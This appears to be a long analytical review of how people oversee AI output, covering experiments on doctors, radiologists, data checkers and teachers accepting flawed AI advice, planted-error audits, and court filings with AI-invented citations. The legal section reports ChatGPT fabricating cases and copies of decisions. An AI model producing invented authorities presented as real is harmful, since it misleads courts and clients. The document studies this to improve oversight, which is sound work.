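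The doctors' own choices helped to hide the AI's error. On average in the first experiment, a doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second. The "highly sensitive" patients recovered more often only because more of them received a drug that worked, but a doctor who counted recoveries under each label would have thought the AI's prediction was right.

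About 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups, so the doctor had to compare treated patients across the groups to discover the mistake. To judge the drug itself, the doctor needed untreated patients for comparison, but only about three in the "highly sensitive" group went untreated. The false label also harmed patients, because about five more of the 30 would have recovered if the doctor had treated the "less sensitive" group as often as the other.

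In the second experiment, doctors could more easily find evidence that the drug did not work. The average doctor saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. Selective treatment therefore cannot fully explain why the doctors rated the drug so highly. Vinas and colleagues point to causal illusion, the tendency to see cause and effect when a treatment and a recovery often occur together. On average, a doctor would have seen about 16 treated "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 8 treated patients in the other group. Someone who forgot the patients who recovered without treatment could take this as evidence that the drug worked and the label was right. Doctors who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more highly.

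Neither experiment shows that the effect is specific to AI. The same researchers had already found it among members of the public in a study that did not attribute the labels to AI, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In the first experiment, the doctors' opinion of the AI's reliability made no detectable difference to how they treated patients.

In a clinic, doctors would know more about each patient, and they usually have good reason to follow an established classification. The participants, who identified themselves as doctors on a survey website, had only the label and the outcome, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. But the experiments made learning easier in one way, because every outcome appeared at once. A doctor who sees one such patient a month, and loses touch with some of them, would find it much harder to notice that a label was wrong. A hospital that pools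 many doctors' records has a better chance, provided it compares patients who received the same treatment.

### Explanations that helped radiologists

Doctors might catch more errors if an AI explained its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats. The last column of the table covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

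| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists with the list of five were by far the most likely to follow a wrong leading diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything not on it. Yet doctors are taught to list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon.

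Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. It may help compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often with it (30%) as with a bare diagnosis (31%). Part of the format's advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step format, but the benefit was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They note that this removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

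The study is good evidence that format matters and that some explanations help. It is weaker evidence that reading the reasoning makes a doctor better at catching errors, because GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format.

### Experienced doctors and students

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI explanations on people with different levels of medical knowledge. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether a mole was cancerous. Written explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Both effects were smaller when the AI gave only its prediction.

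In the other experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely lowered it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* described the doctors' expertise as a "firewall".

However, the experiment cannot show that the doctors recognised the AI's errors, because they were so rarely right without AI that copying those errors would barely have lowered their scores. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each doctor saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them. At 11.5%, a doctor working alone would get about 0.3 of those right on average, so a doctor who copied every wrong answer would lose only that much.

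A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some evidence that experience helps. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors. But this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and did not know the answer. Students know less dermatology, so some of the difference may reflect missing knowledge rather than deference.

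Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with a prediction alone and gained least from a language model's explanation, though the 8-point difference could be due to chance. But doctors who received explanations were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

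Doctors also deferred more when they saw the language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the evidence supports this advice more as a way to preserve independent judgement than as a way to improve accuracy.

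### Doctors' notes in a real clinic

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for copying among doctors treating real patients. Their trial had 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed some of the patients and wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations with patients who used the chatbot on their own averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it.

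The researchers then tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes doctors wrote after reading a report from those they wrote without one. It did little better than guessing. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The result is reasonable evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, since that would probably have changed the style or content of their notes. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would catch a mistake, because the researchers planted no errors and the reports contradicted the doctors' notes in fewer than 6% of cases. If the reports are usually right, doctors will write similar notes whether they accept the reports or think independently. Doctors could also follow the few wrong reports without visibly changing the notes as a whole.

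The doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, too little time to check much of it. The reports still seem to have influenced them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful in making decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

### Good advice that doctors did not use

Doctors can also harm patients by giving an AI too little weight. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish primary care doctors estimated the chance that patients in written cases had a bacterial urinary infection. The doctors then saw either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test they used routinely. The researchers made the two equally accurate and told the doctors how accurate they were. On average, the doctors changed their estimates 41% less after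 the AI prediction than after the dipstick result, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI prediction.

This is close to the comparison that Qazi's trial lacked, since the same information came from two sources. The doctors trusted the AI less than the familiar source, which suggests that they had no general tendency to believe a computer. However, the familiar source was a dipstick rather than a colleague, and the AI gave a prediction without the fluent argument that a chatbot provides.

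The doctors who did use the AI often misread it. A negative dipstick is more informative than a positive one. By the published accuracy figures that Huang and colleagues cite, a patient with a 50% chance of infection before the test has about a 66% chance after a positive result and a 25% chance after a negative one. The doctors took this into account with the dipstick but treated positive and negative AI predictions as equally informative. So they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick, although infection was equally unlikely in both cases.

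Some doctors also saw a dipstick result that the AI had already used. Although the researchers had told them this, they responded to the result almost as strongly as if it were new evidence. Counting one positive dipstick twice would raise the estimated chance of infection in the example from 66% to 79%. A doctor who makes this mistake gives too much weight to the combined evidence, even if they would have given too little to the AI's prediction alone.

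The dermatology experiment gives another sign that doctors relied too little on the AI. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs, but the doctors' first diagnosis with its help was correct only about 33% of the time. The right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they probably often listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

Training might lead doctors to make more use of good advice. Cusacovich and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from GPT-4o after adjustment. But every doctor in the Pakistani trials was trained, so those trials cannot show whether training caused the larger gain, or whether untrained doctors would have followed more of the planted errors. A trial could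 measure both effects by randomly assigning doctors to training and then giving all of them a mix of sound and flawed advice.

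## Experiments on people who check AI marks and AI-extracted figures

Doctors who accept a wrong diagnosis may not know the right one. Two experiments published in 2026 reduced this problem by showing reviewers most of what they needed to check the AI's answer, but both groups of reviewers still let many errors through. In one, online workers compared AI-extracted figures with the tables they supposedly came from. In the other, teachers reviewed an AI mark beside a list of the student's right and wrong answers.

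### Figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, each below a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and either accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and scope 3 other indirect emissions. The researchers wrote the AI's supposed answers themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

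The researchers randomly varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Some workers only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct figure. Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

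| Factor | Figures flagged as wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First three suggestions all wrong, not all right | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker had to type the correct figure | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without typing |
| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Less favourable attitude to AI | More | Higher |

A worker who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, so accuracy of 66% to 68% is not impressive.

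Beck and colleagues emphasise that the typing requirement led workers to accept more wrong figures. But it also led them to reject fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher. That gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The requirement seems to have made workers more reluctant to flag figures, but no better at judging them. Some may have looked for the correct figure to type and found that the AI already had it.

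Accepting more false emissions figures would be a bad trade for a regulator that worries about them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those it flags, so that people who flag errors don't create extra work for themselves. This requires a second group of staff, who have to look at each flagged table again.

The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although every screen showed a summary of those rules. Guessing would have caught half. On one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

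Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but four of the test's seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the same scepticism could lower their accuracy. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in some other way, such as how carefully they read.

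### A mark from a colleague or from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct an AI less readily than they correct a person. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, the list showed four correct answers, so the exercise deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. For others, it showed one, so the exercise deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

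The table shows the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. It would have been 3 points if nobody had changed anything.

| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Fair mark | Gap when a colleague gave it | Gap when an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, although the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis, however, found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

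The label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers left almost half of the error in place, although they had the correct answers in front of them. They left even more of the error when the mark was too lenient, whoever had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored on the mark they were given, meaning their own marks stayed close to it.

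The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who called themselves confident with technology. It had little or no detectable effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and the less confident. The published comparisons measure how much the label changed each group's marks, and a group could show a large effect because it was unusually good at correcting colleagues. They therefore don't quite support the claim in *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School press release, that the younger, better qualified and more confident groups are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Several of the differences between groups may also be due to chance.

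Goulas and colleagues think harshness makes an AI look competent, and they estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect. The evidence is shaky because teachers rated the source's ability only after choosing a mark and, according to the article, considered the AI less able than the colleague in both scenarios.

In practice, AI systems may more often mark too generously than too harshly. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools gave higher average marks than people did. But harsh marks may be a particular risk for the best students. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), three leading systems gave the same degree class as human markers about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst of more than 750 essays.

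### Effort, first impressions, labels and beliefs

Lack of effort probably explains only a few of the missed errors. Beck and colleagues describe the effect of the typing requirement as weak, and workers spent about as long on tables they got wrong as on those they got right. Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle in the emissions task. It cannot explain the teachers' results, because their list gave them the answers. Anchoring is a more likely explanation for those results.

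First impressions had no clear effect on Beck's emissions workers, but they have mattered in other studies. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one, by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw an AI's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses underestimated it. The emissions workers may have needed more than three tables to form an opinion of the AI, and any who did not notice that the first three figures were wrong had no reason to trust it less.

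The Greek teachers deferred to AI even though they were generally sceptical of it. Their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Some knowledge of AI may even increase reliance on it. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew a great deal struck the best balance. The teachers who were confident with technology could resemble the middle group, since they rated their own ability and may have overestimated it.

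Three studies in the review found no automation bias. In one of them, people making employment decisions were more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes about an ethnic minority. A reviewer with such prejudices would be a poor safeguard against a biased system, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Anchoring should be weaker if reviewers reach their own answer first, and several experiments support this. Romeo and Conti report that participants in a study by Agudo and colleagues agreed with wrong AI assessments significantly more often if they saw them before forming a judgement. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports the same benefit in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Buçinca and colleagues tested three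 ways to make people think: deciding before seeing the AI's answer, having to ask for it, and having to wait for it. Such measures reduced agreement with wrong answers more than explanations did. But the Milan radiologists changed correct decisions to match wrong advice about as often when they had decided first.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then showed them an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. When shown these wrong scores, the experts kept their own score 79% of the time, so the AI could have misled them in at most about a fifth of cases. Even experts who failed to notice an error usually kept their original score.

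The drawback is that people also hold on to their own mistakes. When the AI's score was correct or within a point of correct, the experts left 83% of their own scores unchanged, although many of those needed no change. In one biology video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted this when working alone, but the AI correctly flagged it as an error. Cabitza and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti also review, found that doctors who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate overall, even though wrong advice influenced them more.

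Deciding on a mark before seeing the AI's also takes time. Suppose a teacher needs 10 minutes to mark an essay and 3 minutes to compare that mark with the AI's. For 100 essays, marking without AI takes just under 17 hours, and deciding first takes almost 22. Checking only the AI's marks would take 5 hours. If the teacher decided first on a random 20 essays and only checked the other 80, it would take a little over 8 hours and still show how often the teacher and the AI disagree. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), about a trial at British universities, reports that keeping academics in charge may mean that AI saves them no time in the long run.

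Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues found it more demanding to work with the measures that made them think, and they preferred the systems that protected them less. An employer who chooses review software based on what staff prefer could therefore end up with the less safe version.

### Explanations and feedback

Explanations have a poor record as a general remedy. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Romeo and Conti describe studies in which complex explanations overloaded people and very simple ones made them more vulnerable to wrong advice. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. An explanation therefore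 takes time to read and can also lead users to trust the AI more than they should.

People may need to learn which AI explanations to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 papers on people working with AI. They compared each human-AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse (g = −0.31). When they saw explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the estimate's interval included zero.

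No study in the set randomly varied whether people received feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Feedback also takes work, because someone has to establish the right answer. A teacher can discuss a second marker's decision the same week, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Pay and responsibility

The bonus in the emissions experiment was too small to show that money never helps. It went to one worker in ten, so it averaged about 7.5p per eligible worker, or 4% of the fee. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying hard. A larger bonus could not have given them the knowledge of emissions accounting they lacked. If it rewarded only the errors caught, it could also do harm, because reviewers would gain by flagging almost everything.

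Telling people that they are responsible has had mixed results. It had no measurable effect on pilots in the simulator studies but reduced errors among students. In a study of staff selection by Kupfer and colleagues, also covered in Romeo and Conti's review, stressing responsibility did not significantly increase checking, but telling participants that the AI could make errors did. Participants who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Giving that warning takes almost no effort, though the extra checks take time. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy takes more work, because the employer has to find out which of their approvals were wrong.

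Employers' existing incentives can also undermine accuracy. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker, in *Another potential AI problem*, that staff who are rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. Her company asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements, and the most common answer, chosen by 34%, was automation bias.

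### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Employers can similarly plant errors in AI output to test the people who review it. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends doing this from time to time, recording whether reviewers catch the errors and sharing the results anonymously with the team. This gives the employer a detection rate, which ordinary review doesn't provide because the errors reviewers miss aren't counted.

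The method can also estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors among 1,000 documents, and the reviewer catches 14 of them, along with 35 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the detection rate is 70%, so there were about 50 real errors and 15 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between about 5 and 40 real errors. With 100 planted errors and 70 caught, the range narrows to between about 10 and 25. Reading the 100 documents with planted errors, at six minutes each, would add 10 hours to a 100-hour job.

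Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An employer who planted only wrong digits in the emissions tables would have measured a detection rate of 82% and missed that workers caught only 31% of the errors that depended on the rules.

In the *EduPanel* experiment by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 44% of 26 planted errors. An error counted as caught if the expert disagreed with the AI's score. Experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They caught more of the scores that were too high (51%) than of those that were too low (40%). This fits the Greek teachers' greater deference to harsh AI marks, but with so few planted errors the difference could be due to chance.

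The experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores. If only 50 of 1,000 scores were wrong, experts would, at the same rates, flag 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the sound ones, and someone would have to recheck all 117.

Planting errors can measure how alert reviewers are, but it is less certain that it keeps them alert. Dong and colleagues did not test this. The prevalence effect suggests that it should help, though perhaps with more false alarms. Planting errors also carries a safety risk, because if a reviewer misses one and nobody removes it afterwards, the employer has added a mistake to its own records.

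### When people with AI beat the better of the two

A remedy can improve reviewers' performance and still leave them worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on systems older than today's language models. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference between people with AI and the better of the two alone.

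Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
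| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. The bird identifiers could apparently recognise many of the AI's mistakes, while the people reading hotel reviews overruled it when it was right. This is discouraging for human oversight, because reviewers would help least where the AI is better than they are. But these averages, like the residual error rate, do not weight errors by the harm they do.

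Later evidence is similar. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still around 26% to 36%. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) studied teams checking whether social science research could be reproduced, and found that AI gave them no advantage over working without it.

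Berger and colleagues argue that such averages underestimate what people could do. The typical study they reanalysed gave participants 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no correct answers to learn from. A professional who uses the same system for a year, and is told when it has failed, might learn where it fails.

Most of these experiments also had the person and the AI do the same whole task, with the person making the final decision. *AutoAnalysis* links dividing the work to better results. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. For the emissions tables, software could confirm that each figure appears under the right year and scope, leaving people who know the accounting rules to check whether the figure meets them.

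## Invented citations in court filings and consultants' reports

On 18 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted to a New York bankruptcy judge that one of its motions contained AI hallucinations. The firm had mandatory AI training, written rules about checking and a separate review of citations, but it learned of the errors from the opposing lawyers. A citation should be easier to check than a diagnosis or a mammogram, because the reviewer can look up the source and compare the two. But a long document may contain dozens of citations, and the person who has to check them is often the one who used AI to save time.

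### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and said that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and supplied what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

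In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel punished the two lawyers and their firm for filing the false cases and for defending them. He fined them $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

### The safeguards at Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell could not blame a limited subscription or claim that it did not know the risk. The firm filed an emergency motion for provisional relief on 9 April for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner, described the firm's safeguards in a letter to the judge.

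Lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has finished. In the training, the firm warns of invented cases, misread authorities and false quotations, and tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual repeats the instruction and requires lawyers to check every answer and citation independently. Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, but he did not explain why or name the AI tool. In the simulator experiments, telling students that they had to check the aid's instructions had made no reliable difference either.

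The firm also had a process for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI. That review missed the AI's errors and others that seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes. This is the more worrying failure, because the review didn't depend on the drafters admitting that they had used AI. Dietderich took responsibility for the filing's accuracy, but he learned of the errors only on the evening of 16 April, a week after the firm submitted it. The next day he telephoned the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, to thank its lawyers for pointing out the errors and to apologise.

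ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports around three dozen errors in total, some of them clerical. If three independent checks each missed a fifth of the errors, fewer than 1% would survive, so the draft would have needed about 4,500 errors for 36 to get through. It is far more likely that some checks never happened, or that each person relied on someone else's.

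The firm's list of corrections covers 21 passages in the motion. In most of them, the motion cited a real decision but gave a wrong page, volume, quotation or description. One correction, for example, replaced a quotation from a 2014 appeals court decision about blocked assets. Other corrections replaced or removed authorities that an AI appeared to have invented, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

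The firm then reread everything else it had filed in the case and found more mistakes, including incorrect subtitles for reports by Amnesty International and the United Nations human rights office. It did not believe that AI had caused these, but an outsider could not have told from the mistakes whether it had.

Opposing counsel could also have read the citations too late, because the motion asked for some orders without prior notice to the other side. Bankruptcy law allows such requests in urgent cases, and a judge can grant them before any opponent has read the motion.

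### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. It listed 712 decisions by the end of that year, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 decisions in the database on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. By late November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

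Each of Charlotin's 2,184 entries is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, except in some decisions that he includes as a judgement call. Many entries record only a warning, and most of the American ones involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

The database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain false citations or how many filings people wrote with AI. A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin hears of the decision. Suppose 1,000 filings contain false citations one year and readers notice 10% of them, which gives 100 cases. If the next year has only 500 such filings but readers notice 30%, the count rises to 150 even though the number of such filings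 has halved.

The quarterly count has been falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. Both conclusions depend on an incomplete count. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, yet the database listed only 712 at the end of 2025. In that case, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will probably find more from 2026 too. The fall may be real, but the figures for the latest quarters are the least complete.

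Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations and found no spike after generative AI became common. According to their summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before lawyers had ChatGPT. This doesn't show that hallucinations are rare, because a million citations would contain 60,000 defective ones at that rate, and a few thousand invented ones would hardly be noticeable among them. Sobel, Liu and Park also say that hallucinations are very hard to separate from human error at this scale.

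The finding corrects the impression that citations were reliable before AI. But a reader can usually still find a case despite a typing error in the page number, whereas an invented case sends the reader looking for something that doesn't exist. Sobel, Liu and Park make a similar distinction, asking first whether a citation, even a technically imperfect one, leads to a real authority, and then whether the document describes that authority defensibly.

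### Who gets caught

Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

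Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used Charlotin's database to study 114 American cases in which a lawyer submitted the filing. The court orders ran from June 2023 to October 2025 and involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 of the orders named the AI tool, which in 18 of them was some version of ChatGPT.

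Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by solo and small practices, so they would make up most of the list even if every firm were equally careful. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that they are more careless. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes. Lawyers who work alone might well make more of these errors, since they have no colleague to check a brief and may not be able to afford a good legal database, but having both didn't prevent the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell.

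Lawyers' explanations are mostly about time and trust. Pfefferkorn lists heavy caseloads, reliance on co-counsel, junior lawyers and support staff, and personal problems such as illness or caring for relatives. In many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI could produce false results. In a federal case in Delaware, a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

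People who face punishment have an obvious motive to plead overwork. The explanation is still plausible, because careful checking takes a lot of time.

### Real cases with false descriptions

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds. They planted errors of each kind in excerpts from older briefs, added some false case summaries written by language models, and tested whether AI could find the errors. The table shows how well OpenAI's GPT-5 did when it could search for the cases.

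| Error | What a checker has to do | How many GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look it up | Reliably found |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Look up the reference and compare the names | Reliably found |
| The page number is wrong | Open the cited page | 52.8% |
| A word or two of a quotation is wrong | Compare the quotation with the decision | 95.2% |
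| The decision does not support the claim | Read the relevant part of the decision | 83.2% |

The last kind takes a person the most work to find. Courts are now seeing prominent examples of it from lawyers who cited real cases. In one of them, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version the next day, in which he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

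Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and was running its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense the brief's arguments. He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. As at Sullivan & Cromwell, the opponents found the errors that the firm's checks had missed.

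In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (July 2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself and held that the firm's safeguards excused it from joint responsibility. The ruling gives firms a reason to adopt safeguards, but it rewards them even when those safeguards fail.

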